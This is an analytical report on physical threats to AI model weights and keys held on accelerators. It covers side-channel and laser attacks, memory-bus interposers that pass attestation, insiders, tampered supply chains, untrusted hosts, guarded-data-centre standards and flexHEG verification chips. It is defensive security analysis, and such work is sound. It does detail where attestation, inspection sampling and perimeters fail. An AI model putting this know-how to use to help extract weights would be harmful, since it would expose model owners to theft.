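Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*, attacked AMD-Xilinx's DPU, a commercial neural-network accelerator that customers load onto an FPGA. AMD encrypts the design to keep its workings secret, but the encryption doesn't change what the finished circuit radiates. According to *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), that radiation revealed how the accelerator moves data and schedules its work.

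The number of weights the team recovered is less certain. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such attacks, lists the work as recovering the network's structure and 8-bit weights, and notes that the attacker has to choose the inputs carefully. An AI-written review of the team's conference talk credits them with recovering every parameter, but that is too weak a source to support a figure. There is firmer evidence that keeping an accelerator's design secret offers little protection against someone who can measure the device.

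Recovering weights from a GPU is also unusual. Of the six GPU attacks listed in the survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, only *BarraCUDA* does so. The other five recover only features of the architecture, such as the number and type of layers. Across all kinds of hardware, most demonstrations of weight recovery stop at a single 3-by-3 grid of weights. Secondary accounts tend to leave out how rare and limited weight recovery is. For example, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes *BarraCUDA* as reconstructing model parameters with high accuracy, which is true of the weights it recovered but could easily suggest that it recovered a whole model.

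A model's architecture is easier to steal than its weights, partly because coarse patterns, such as how long each layer takes, can reveal it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks that detect these patterns with software alone, by sharing a GPU with the victim. A competitor might well value the architecture, but couldn't run the model without its weights.

An imperfect copy of the weights may be good enough for an attacker, depending on the network. Lee and colleagues write that neural networks generally tolerate small random errors. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the parameters of image classifiers, and found some of them quite fragile. MobileNet needed a correlation of at least 0.9994 between the copied and original weights to keep its accuracy above about 78 per cent, and the best extraction they knew of reached 0.9975. DenseNet-121 still classified 80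 per cent of images correctly at a correlation of 0.997.

The tolerance evidently varies between networks, and none of these was a language model. In a real extraction, early mistakes also make later ones more likely, because the attacker uses the weights of one layer to calculate the inputs to the next. This is a serious problem for a model with a hundred layers, but published attacks haven't encountered it because most stop after the first layer or two.

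### Optical readout of accelerators

As of December 2026, no known public report describes anyone reading weights or keys optically from a data-centre accelerator. The successful extractions cited in Mitard and colleagues' 2025 review of laser logic state imaging came from FPGA registers and microcontroller SRAM.

The nearest results come from imaging chips, and none of these images revealed a model's weights. *Kraken* includes infrared images taken through the back of the Jetson Orin Nano's chip. They show the outlines of the GPU's processing blocks, which are far larger than a memory cell, but reveal nothing about the stored data. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that used laser imaging on an in-memory accelerator, an experimental type of chip whose memory cells do the multiplication themselves. The memory is laid out so regularly that the images showed which regions were active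 for each layer of the network. The researchers used this to work out the model's architecture, but not its weights.

In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) did infer weights, but only in a simulation. They simulated a 256-by-128 array of memristors, which are components that store a number as an electrical resistance and keep it without power. They added the small currents that a laser would cause and estimated the stored values from the change in the output, with up to 99.7 per cent accuracy. However, the simulation treated each memristor as a simple resistor. Mainstream data-centre GPUs don't store weights in memristors, so the result has little bearing on them even if it holds up in hardware.

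The lack of a public result is some evidence that the attack is hard, and the sizes of the memory cells are independent evidence of this. But researchers have had less opportunity to try, because a data-centre GPU is expensive to ruin and they can't write known keys into its fuses to check their readings. An intelligence agency could afford the chips and would have no reason to publish a success, so the public record is a better guide to what universities and security firms can do than to what states can do.

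## What a guarded data centre protects against, and what it misses

In nearly all the attacks described so far, the researchers had physical possession of the chip or server. Chip makers rely on this need for possession when they decide which attacks a product should withstand. Their approach works best when the owner of the weights runs the data centre, or trusts the company that does, because the operator then also wants to keep every attacker out.

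### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

The vendors argue that the data centre's operator is responsible for stopping physical attacks, because an attacker needs possession of the device and the device sits in a guarded building. Sakurai similarly points out that installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine, and concludes that servers in tightly guarded cloud data centres resist physical attacks better than other servers.

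According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines, customers have to trust whoever hosts the running hardware not to tap its memory bus, disturb its voltage or open its chips. They don't have to trust the host's software administrators, or technicians who handle the machine only while it is off.

The vendors kept to this position after the attacks of 2025. Intel said in October 2025 that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations, and it responded similarly to the Battering RAM team in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In its September 2026 bulletin on optical probing, AMD advises customers to keep systems closed except during maintenance or repair by authorized staff.

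Vendors don't promise protection against attacks that their threat models exclude, but they may still release a fix if firmware can provide one. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone run their own code on the processor's security controller. The attack required physical access and fell outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware fixes for several server processors, some of them in December 2025.

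NVIDIA's position is more awkward, because its confidential computing depends on other companies' processors. Nertney and Mandakolathur list among its goals that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data or code. NVIDIA's GPU encrypts everything it sends over PCIe. But Intel or AMD provides the encryption for the host CPU's DDR memory, and both companies exclude interposer attacks on it from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could easily believe that the memory was protected against them.

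On servers with eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode doesn't encrypt traffic between the GPUs, so it also relies on the data centre's guards to protect that link. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Yifan-Tan asked whether a physical attacker could compromise that traffic. The answer was yes, though with difficulty. Equipment that can decode NVIDIA's proprietary link is probably hard to get, the attacker would probably need to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. The first obstacle could weaken if suitable tools come onto the market.

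Nertney and Mandakolathur also consider guards insufficient. They write that the highest level of trust takes more than restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks, and has to start with checks on the hardware before anyone first switches it on. This is an argument for attestation, which NVIDIA sells, but it also fairly describes the limits of a guarded perimeter.

### What guards deny an attacker

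Laboratory attacks need time, bulky tools and usually the freedom to take the chip away, and a guarded data centre denies attackers all three. The team that read an FPGA's key in 2018 needed hours at a microscope to learn the memory's layout. The cheaper station of 2020 still fills a desk. *BarraCUDA* recorded one small computer's electromagnetic radiation for ten days, with a probe close to the opened device. Anyone attempting this work between two server racks would be noticed.

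An attacker gains little by stealing the accelerator and working on it elsewhere, because unplugging it cuts the power to its memory, which then loses the weights and session keys.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for guarding AI hardware. It comes from a task force of security staff from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, the top of RAND's scale of attackers. The standard's physical rules draw on the US government's specifications for rooms where people handle classified intelligence.

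| Measure | What the draft requires | What it denies an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened zones | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; no windows unless safety codes demand them | Unnoticed entry |
| Double-door entry | Two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors against tailgating | Following a member of staff inside |
| Two-person presence | Two people with the highest clearance at all times; an escort and an activity log for everyone else | Time alone with a machine |
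| Device ban | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Recording or transmitting from inside |
| Shielded racks | A reduction of 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz | Radio emissions that carry data |
| Alarm response | Within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material | Time after a break-in |

A reduction of 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. *Kraken* reports picking up a graphics card's radiation from up to a metre away but extracting very little about its weights, so a rack that met this specification should make such eavesdropping from outside hopeless.

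The two alarm times come from the rules for classified documents. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if material is out in the open and 15 if it is locked in approved containers while the room is empty. An accelerator that runs day and night can't go into a safe, so the shorter time seems to fit better. Both times are much too short for an intruder to do laboratory work on a chip. However, the alarm doesn't protect against people who are allowed in, because they don't set it off.

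The draft also limits how fast data can leave. Machines that use the weights sit in what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, where hardware caps outgoing traffic so that copying a model would take impractically long. With a hypothetical cap of one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to get out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy institute report that drew on interviews and other input from 21 security experts, calls weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on by word of mouth.

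Keys have no such protection. At the same rate, a 256-bit key would leave in about a quarter of a millisecond, and it fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters. The perimeter therefore protects well against theft of the weights but poorly against theft of the key that decrypts them, which is a danger if the encrypted weights are also outside. Thiergart and colleagues reduce the risk from stolen attestation keys by cutting the whole SL5 network off from outside networks. Someone who smuggled out such a key would then have no key server to send a forged report to.

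Because the network is isolated, it can't serve the public. The draft covers training, research and use inside the company, so a model that answers customers over the internet needs other arrangements.

Existing data centres probably fall well short of all this. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated informally that most frontier laboratories had just about finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, which is aimed at crime syndicates and insiders. They may have improved since. IAPS also finds that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and expects many to be built outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. The draft leaves open whether outsiders get much assurance when a company certifies its own rooms without government inspection.

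### What the hardware holds at each stage

A guarded data centre protects a machine only while it is inside, and only from people the guards keep out. How much these gaps matter depends on which secrets the hardware holds at the time. The table applies to an NVIDIA server with confidential computing switched on.

| Stage | Weights | Session keys | Weight-decryption key | Permanent identity keys |
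|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, before first use | None | None | None | Present |
| Running | In the GPU's memory | Present | On the host while it loads the weights | Present |
| Switched off for service, repair or disposal | Lost | Destroyed | Lost from memory | Present |

The temporary secrets that lead most directly to the weights exist only in a running machine, which is normally inside the guarded data centre. A chip's identity keys stay in it for its whole life, even if it leaves the data centre.

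### Insiders and maintenance staff

Someone who works in the hall can reach running machines, and therefore every secret in the table. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers expected attackers to include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement. Police with a warrant, or a host country's security service, can get the guards to let them in.

Public cases show that insiders steal, though none of those found here involves an attack on an accelerator. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who had legitimate access to documents on chip design and left with more than 500 of them. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* describes a case closer to a physical attack. The supervisor allegedly took processors, memory and hard drives out of Homeland Security PCs and replaced them with inferior parts, causing an estimated $105,800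 in damage. The machines were office computers and the motive was resale, but installing an interposer requires the same kind of access to hardware.

The main defence against a corrupt technician is to require two people to be present. If one technician in a hundred would take a bribe (an invented figure) and managers pair technicians at random, both members would take a bribe in only about one pair in 10,000. The real protection is smaller, because the attacker can choose whom to approach and corrupt colleagues may arrange to work together. The federal guidance behind the draft suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

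The second person also has to know the hardware well enough to recognise tampering. An escort who can't tell an interposer from an ordinary part of a memory slot will stop someone from carrying off a server but may well miss a small addition to it. The draft requires the escort to hold the highest clearance, but clearance is evidence of reliability, not skill with hardware.

Vetting helps less than it would in a government facility, because a company can use only the records that a private employer may lawfully see. Under the draft, staff fill in a private version of the US government's background form. The company rechecks people at the lowest of five levels every 18 months and those at the highest every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this vetting may not be enough against states, and suggest that companies may need government help.

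TEE.fail and Battering RAM both need physical access and software access, so operators can also protect against them by giving the two to different staff. If the people who open servers have no administrator accounts, and administrators don't enter the hall, no single insider has both. An operator that is trustworthy as a company can enforce this division.

### Attacks that fit into a service visit

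Guards mainly limit how long an outsider spends with a machine, which works against laser microscopy but less well against a device that someone installs once and leaves in place. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM team argues that an attacker needs only brief access. KU Leuven adds that the attack leaves no trace. A technician has a reason to be there with the case open, so installing the device sets off no alarm to start the five-minute countdown.

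Software checks are also unlikely to detect an interposer, since Battering RAM's passes the tests that servers run at startup. Someone would have to look inside the machine to find it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the attestation report records that AMD's test was completed, so the customer would see a clean report.

The secrets at risk are those in the host's memory, which can include the weight-decryption key while the host is using it. On Intel servers, they also include the key that certifies attestation keys. If an attacker takes that key from a machine on the owner's list of trusted processors, they can forge reports that pass a check against the list, so the list's reliability depends on how well every machine on it is guarded.

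The evidence for a quick, undetected attack on a current AI server is weaker than these accounts may suggest. Battering RAM worked on DDR4 memory, and the newest servers use DDR5. TEE.fail works on DDR5, but its recording equipment has to be connected while the secret crosses the memory bus, so it would be harder to hide from a colleague. The researchers worked on their own servers, so nobody has publicly tested how much a technician could do during a supervised visit.

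### Hardware tampered with before delivery

New hardware passes through factories, warehouses and trucks before it reaches a guarded data centre. It holds no weights at that point, and its only secrets are its permanent keys. An attacker might read a chip's identity key and send the chip on, or might add something to the hardware that steals secrets after the owner installs it.

The first seems unlikely for accelerators at present. Opening the package would probably destroy the chip, which would be hard to hide from the buyer, and a careful key server wouldn't accept a GPU's identity alone.

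The second is more serious because, once the owner installs a compromised part, the guards protect it along with everything else. IAPS lists compromised parts among the neglected threats, including cables, cooling and power equipment as well as chips, and considers parts made in China especially risky. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team warned about memory modules in particular, which an attacker could alter during manufacturing or shipping. Attestation wouldn't necessarily reveal such a change, because it measures a chip's identity, firmware and settings and doesn't inspect the hardware around the chip.

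There is good evidence that equipment is poorly secured before delivery. Thieves have taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026, according to an NBC investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. One theft in Reno accounted for $38 million. The thieves hack accounts, ram vehicles and fake GPS signals. Osborne (2026) writes in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are also getting into global distribution.

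These thieves want to sell the goods, so the reports show that criminals can get at the hardware, not that anyone has tampered with it. A spy would have the harder task of returning the equipment without anyone noticing it had been gone. Recovered goods are an exception, because the owner already knows that strangers have had them. *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists* (Morales, 2026) describes how US authorities found about $1 million of data-centre equipment and $300,000 of copper wire at a truck stop near Chicago. An owner who put recovered servers straight into a hall with valuable weights would take a considerable risk to save a modest amount of money.

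Thiergart and colleagues want companies to inspect critical parts before first use, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work. Sampling is a sensible way to find a fault that affects a whole product line, but a poor way to find a few altered units. If 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered, a random sample of 100 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the company would have to examine about 2,600 and recognize any altered unit among them.

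Inspection is weakest against changes to the chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone who can alter the design during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. This attack requires access to a chip factory or the design files, so cheaper lasers don't make it any easier.

### Repair and disposal

An operator may let a failed accelerator leave the perimeter to go back to its maker, or an old one to go to a reseller or scrapyard. An attacker could extract much less from these chips than from a running machine, because the weights and temporary keys are gone, except perhaps for a faint imprint in SRAM.

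Identity keys stay in the hardware after it is retired, so a processor that is still on the owner's list of trusted machines keeps its privileges after it leaves the guarded data centre. The danger is more concrete for the host's CPU than for the accelerator, because researchers have already extracted attestation keys from CPUs cheaply. The owner can easily prevent this by removing each machine from the list before it leaves.

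As of December 2026, no known public report describes anyone recovering weights or keys from an accelerator that its owner had sent for repair or thrown away. This is weak evidence of safety, because the owner would have no way of noticing such a theft. A better reason for calm is that few secrets remain on such an accelerator, which suggests that disposal is the least worrying of these routes for weights.

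Repairs can also cause false alarms. In an advisory about its Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA explains that its diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty channel of HBM by programming fuses, so that the GPU can keep working. This changes the measurements that attestation checks. Older drivers don't recognize the change and report a mismatch, as they might for a compromised chip. NVIDIA fixed this in a later driver, but until operators update, their staff may get used to dismissing failed attestations. They could then dismiss one from a chip that came back from a repair shop tampered with.

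### Why cheaper tools weaken the chip but not the fence

A chip's own protection ages differently from the data centre's physical security, because the chip's resistance to attack is mostly fixed when the factory makes it. After that, the cost of defeating it depends on the price of equipment and on how much other people have published, and both tend to change in the attacker's favour while the chip is in service. The owner can't fit a stronger memory encryption engine to a processor already in the rack.

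How well a perimeter protects a data centre depends on factors such as how large a bribe a guard would demand, how likely an intruder is to go to prison, and how quickly someone responds to the alarm. None of these changes when a laser microscope becomes ten times cheaper. The operator can also strengthen the perimeter at any time by hiring more guards or adding a second door.

Falling laboratory prices therefore make fairly little difference to an owner with strong guards. If the machines are in an unguarded office or a stranger's warehouse, the cost of the laboratory work is the only protection, and the owner loses it as prices fall.

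Some attack tools have become smaller as well as cheaper, which makes access easier too. Guards would notice a microscope the size of a desk, but they could miss a €50 interposer in a memory slot. An attacker who installs one doesn't have to remove the chip or stay with it. The perimeter is therefore weaker against interposers, though it still protects as well as before against attacks that need large equipment.

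Cheaper tools could also lead more groups to seek physical access to chips. When laboratory work cost a million dollars, few groups could make use of a corrupt technician. Once it costs a few thousand, many more have a reason to look for one, so guards may face more attempts even though no single attempt has become easier. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 5 per cent over five attempts and about 40 per cent over fifty. No public data show whether bribery attempts at data centres are rising, but an operator that set its staffing rules when only states could exploit physical access may need stricter ones now.

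## Accelerators run by a party the weight owner does not trust

If a building's operator is trying to steal the weights, the guards it controls help by keeping out anyone who might discover the theft. The operator can also open a server at any hour and supply whatever power and cooling a long experiment needs, so only the chip and its enclosure protect the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for a setting in which the model's owner, the user who sends prompts, and the provider of the machines do not trust one another. They assume that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. But they class physical attacks among the risks that a system inherits from its components, and accept that some of these risks may fall outside the threat model. They also report that RAND wants TEEs to include protection against physical attacks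 whenever leading states might try to steal the model. Intel and AMD rely on the data centre's guards to prevent interposer attacks, so their TEEs do not protect against these attacks if the owner suspects that the data centre's operator would steal the weights.

The risk depends on how long the holder has the machine, whether anyone would notice a chip ruined in a failed attempt, and how much one success yields. Separate keys for each site limit what a stolen key can open, but every copy of a model contains the same weights, so a thief needs to succeed at only one site.

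### Rented cloud machines

Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that OpenAI runs some of its most demanding work, including ChatGPT, on Blackwell servers in Google's cloud. These servers hold OpenAI's weights, and Google, which develops Gemini, is one of OpenAI's main rivals. Buck describes a preview on a different type of machine as the first cloud offering of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. The ChatGPT servers therefore probably ran without it at the time, which left OpenAI relying on Google's good conduct. There is no sign that Google has abused this position.

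A cloud provider keeps its machines for years, but the weights stay in memory only while the customer is renting the machines. The provider also owns thousands of identical chips that it can practise attacks on.

The customer would probably not notice a ruined chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Few of these may have involved a dead chip, but a customer used to frequent failures has little reason to ask about one more, and the provider handles the repairs.

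One success could expose a whole model, since one large server can hold all its weights.

The provider may not need to attack a chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the service that releases the decryption key runs in the provider's own cloud, the provider has physical and network access to it and could bypass the service's rules. Physical attacks on chips become relevant once the owner has moved the service outside the provider's control. The provider might still get the key by sending the service a forged attestation report.

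### A customer's premises, at home or abroad

In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) began to offer Anthropic's Claude models inside customers' own data centres. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer supplies space and power, while AWS installs and runs the machines and meets Anthropic's security requirements. Interested organizations include Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the offer covers Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, as well as Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Google has a similar service for Gemini in preview.

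Amazon says its hardware gives its staff no access to customers' data, which reassures the bank. Anthropic worries instead that the bank, or the government of the country where it operates, could open a server and access the weights.

The customer has the machines in its building for the length of the contract. A ruined chip is more likely to attract attention than in a rented cloud, because AWS runs the machines and should notice when one fails, and the customer, who would be the suspect, doesn't keep the repair records. AWS might still miss a device that records traffic without interrupting the service, particularly if the customer controls who enters the room. One successful attack could again expose the full model, even if its other copies run in well-guarded data centres.

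When accelerators are housed abroad, the host government can also order access to them, and a contract offers little protection against that. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a US export rule of January 2025 that addressed this risk. The rule would have required certain foreign data centres running controlled models to protect the weights even from rogue employees with physical access. The US government dropped it in May 2025.

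The company OPAQUE has since published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to lock weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. The demonstration therefore gives little indication of how well the scheme would resist someone who has the hardware and a stolen signing key.

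### Devices in the field

A model inside a product leaves its owner's control when the product is sold. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are used in cameras and drones, and researchers have recovered some weights from them by recording their radio emissions. A buyer can spend as long as they like attacking a Jetson, and if they break it, they can replace it without explaining the loss to anyone. If the attack succeeds, they have the model that runs in every other unit of the product.

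The owner's main protection is that small devices hold small models, which are usually worth less. A captured military drone may be an exception, and its captors may have access to a state's laboratories. Petrie and colleagues suggest that drones could carry chips that prove how their AI is configured, but add that it would be very hard to ensure that nobody swaps the chip out once a conflict begins.

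### Chips that prove to another state how they are used

If two states agreed to limit the computation used to train any one model, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to show inspectors its code or weights. The accelerators could supply that proof, although the state holding them might want to falsify it.

No such treaty exists. If one did, a state holding the chips would have years to work on them, a large supply to practise on and help from its own intelligence agency. Other states would notice a ruined chip only if someone kept a register of the chips and asked about any that were missing. Compromising a single chip would matter less than in the other settings, because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators. The state would have to tamper with most of them or find a flaw that it could exploit cheaply across all of them.

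The most developed proposal for such chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist, originated the idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. A flexHEG device has two main parts. The *guarantee processor* sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can monitor the data and instructions that pass in and out. The *secure enclosure* surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor.

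To check compliance with a limit on training, the guarantee processor in each device counts the computation its accelerator performs. The processors exchange these counts over encrypted links, add them up, and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. The other state can verify the signature without learning the exact total.

The guarantee processor can also encrypt weights before they leave the device, so only other approved devices can decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. A model's owner could place it on another state's flexHEG devices, and that state could run it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

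If the parties want rules enforced as well as checked, the processor can block forbidden work. It could also disable the accelerator unless the holder installs a firmware update about every three months.

An enclosure used to verify past conduct only has to show traces of tampering, but one used to bind a state's future conduct has to wipe its keys and disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through.

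Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres then being planned. They estimated that accelerators with the parts built in would displace older ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the study came out, this would happen between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Meeting the 2027 target would therefore require adding parts to existing accelerators or changing their firmware. Both are quicker, but an attacker can separate an added part from the accelerator more easily than a built-in one, and new firmware still depends on the chip's existing physical protection. The think tank IFP has proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million, which would aim for a mature prototype and leave production to industry.

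### The threat models behind flexHEG

Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, who cheats only if they expect to get away with it, from an overt one, who doesn't mind being caught. They consider four uses.

| Use | Suspected attacker | Covert or overt | Devices the attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | An AI company | Covert | Few enough to report as lost, unless the tampering is hard to detect |
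| Verifying a treaty | A state | Covert | Many, if the aim is forbidden training |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state | Either | Thousands or millions, if the aim is to escape licensing |
| Protecting weights | An outsider or a rogue employee | Either | Possibly one |

For domestic regulation, they model a cheating company on Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. They think a company would limit any physical tampering to a few trusted staff, for fear of whistleblowers. The example isn't very reassuring, since Volkswagen's deception lasted for years.

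States could put hundreds of specialists on a covert operation and thousands on an open one. They might also help design the chips that are supposed to bind them. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the enclosure's design towards one vulnerable to a particular laser attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible remedy in which two rival blocs each supply a security processor and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. The blocs could also nest one enclosure inside the other.

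In the fourth use, whoever runs the accelerators is assumed to want to protect the weights. That assumption fails in a controlled deployment on another state's devices, where the attacker is the state that holds the hardware. Breaking a single device may be enough to extract the weights. If the model is spread over several accelerators, one device would yield only part of the weights unless it also yielded a key to the rest.

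In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements, Dalrymple (2025) says that the rules should hold even if the owner has covert help from foreign governments, and that a chip someone slices open should end up useless and empty of data. He is confident that developers can write software with no exploitable bugs, but calls protection against electromagnetic and physical attacks "less clearly possible". Aarne and Petrie are more cautious, and write that, at least initially, nobody could consider the enclosure perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access.

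The falling cost of physical attacks is a serious problem for controlled deployment. Dalrymple and Petrie et al. both describe versions in which the model's owner could not later withdraw access. Whoever held the hardware could then keep trying to extract the weights for as long as they were worth having, while laboratory equipment got cheaper. Early flexHEGs would be poorly suited to holding weights whose theft would be a disaster.

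### How secure is secure enough

Petrie and Aarne ask only that getting round the system cost more than it is worth for "most actors in most circumstances". They expect outside checks, such as random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, to make up for weaknesses in the hardware.

They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent and write that surprise inspections under it made cheating less worthwhile. This is a bad example because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member.

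Their general approach is sound for limits on training, because a cheat has to tamper with many devices. If inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of all devices and a state has altered *n* of them, the chance that they examine at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for testing newly made devices, but it applies equally to devices in use. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device when a state has altered 1,000 of them, but a 0.1 per cent chance when it has altered a single device to steal weights.

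Other measures in their plan do more against a single theft, because they make a missing or idle chip harder to explain:

- an international register would record who holds each device;
- owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction;
- each device would log when it was switched off, and the owner would have to account for the gaps;
- tamper-resistant cameras would watch installed clusters.

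Most of these measures could also help a company that places model weights on a customer's premises, and the company can write them into a contract without waiting for a treaty.

### When the risk of being caught is enough

Many operators who could attack a chip never will, because they have too much to lose. If Google stole OpenAI's weights and OpenAI found out, Google would face a major lawsuit and could lose much of its cloud business. Contracts are a further deterrent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS's service terms include its restriction on staff access and that a third party has reviewed the design. On this view, lawyers and auditors already handle the problem, and hardware that can resist its own operator is an expensive way to solve it.

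The objection can be put as a comparison. An attack is worth attempting if

*sV* > *C* + *qL*,

where *s* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the weights to the thief, *C* the cost of the attack, *q* the chance of being caught and *L* the loss that follows.

Suppose a customized model is worth $2 million to a thief and an attack has a one-in-four chance of success, for an expected gain of $500,000. A reputable hosting company with a 5 per cent chance of being caught and $100 million to lose faces an expected penalty of $5 million, so the attack would not be worthwhile whether the equipment costs $1 million or $110,000. A shell company that can close down overnight has almost nothing to lose, so the equipment would have deterred it at $1 million but would not at $110,000.

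A frontier model is worth billions, so even the old, higher price of the attack equipment is small compared with the possible gain. Only the difficulty of the attack and the fear of being caught hold back an operator who can afford it.

Deterrence therefore works when the operator is an established company, the owner can take it to court, and a theft is likely to be discovered. The last condition is the least certain, because the original model stays on its owner's servers and the thief can use the copy in private. The owner would probably learn of the theft from a witness. An attack that involves a rented laboratory and a large team produces more witnesses than one that a few people carry out on a desk, so cheaper and smaller equipment may reduce the chance of being caught as well as the cost.

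Deterring a company also doesn't deter everyone inside it, because a technician who sells weights doesn't bear the company's losses. An honest company will, however, try to stop the technician.

States are harder to deter, because no court can compel them and they can protect their own thieves. Petrie and colleagues accept that inspections and intelligence could make flexHEGs unnecessary between states that trust each other enough. In their simple model, a treaty would hold if cheating were detected early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning an AI race at 75 per cent or less. The participants would also have to believe that an unregulated race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and not prefer victory too strongly to the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and they concern large-scale cheating that other states can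 respond to in time, whereas catching a state that has already copied another's weights doesn't get them back.

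## Protection built into the chip and its enclosure

An owner who can't rely on guards or deterrence needs hardware that resists attack by whoever holds it. Engineers have built such hardware for decades, mostly to protect keys in banks' security modules and smartcards. Very little of it has had to protect a chip that draws 700 watts and exchanges terabytes of data per second with neighbouring chips.

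*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines four terms that people often confuse. A tamper-evident device shows an inspector that someone has attacked it. A tamper-responding device acts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys. A tamper-resistant device costs more to attack than some attackers can afford, and a tamper-proof device is beyond the skill and budget of every relevant attacker. The last two definitions depend on attackers' budgets, so a tamper-proof device can become tamper-resistant when laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

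| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and sensors over the back of the chip | Reading or disturbing circuits with light | Traffic on memory modules and links |
| Enclosure that erases keys | Opening the device to reach the parts inside | Data that leaves the enclosure in normal use |
| Memory encryption with integrity and freshness | Recognizing, altering or replaying data in memory | Data inside the processor |
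| Encrypted links | Recording traffic between accelerators | Data in the accelerators at either end |
| Separate, short-lived keys | Using one stolen key on other devices or at later dates | Whatever the stolen key already opens |

### Covering the back of the chip

Laser attacks reach the transistors through bare silicon. Covering the silicon with an opaque coating does little to stop them unless the chip can detect the coating's removal. Krachenfels and colleagues point out that an attacker can remove a passive coating without any consequence.

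In one design that researchers have tested, light emitters and sensors in the silicon check that the coating is intact. In their study of the cheaper laser station, Krachenfels and colleagues note that the sensors use too much power for battery-powered key memory. The key extracted in 2018 was stored in that kind of memory, so this defence would not have suited the best-known target.

*Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on chips that work only when a secret key is loaded, lists several alternatives. A circuit can monitor the thickness of the silicon. A metal layer between two polymers can block infrared light. Microscopic pyramids inside the chip can scatter the reflected beam and scramble the attacker's measurement.

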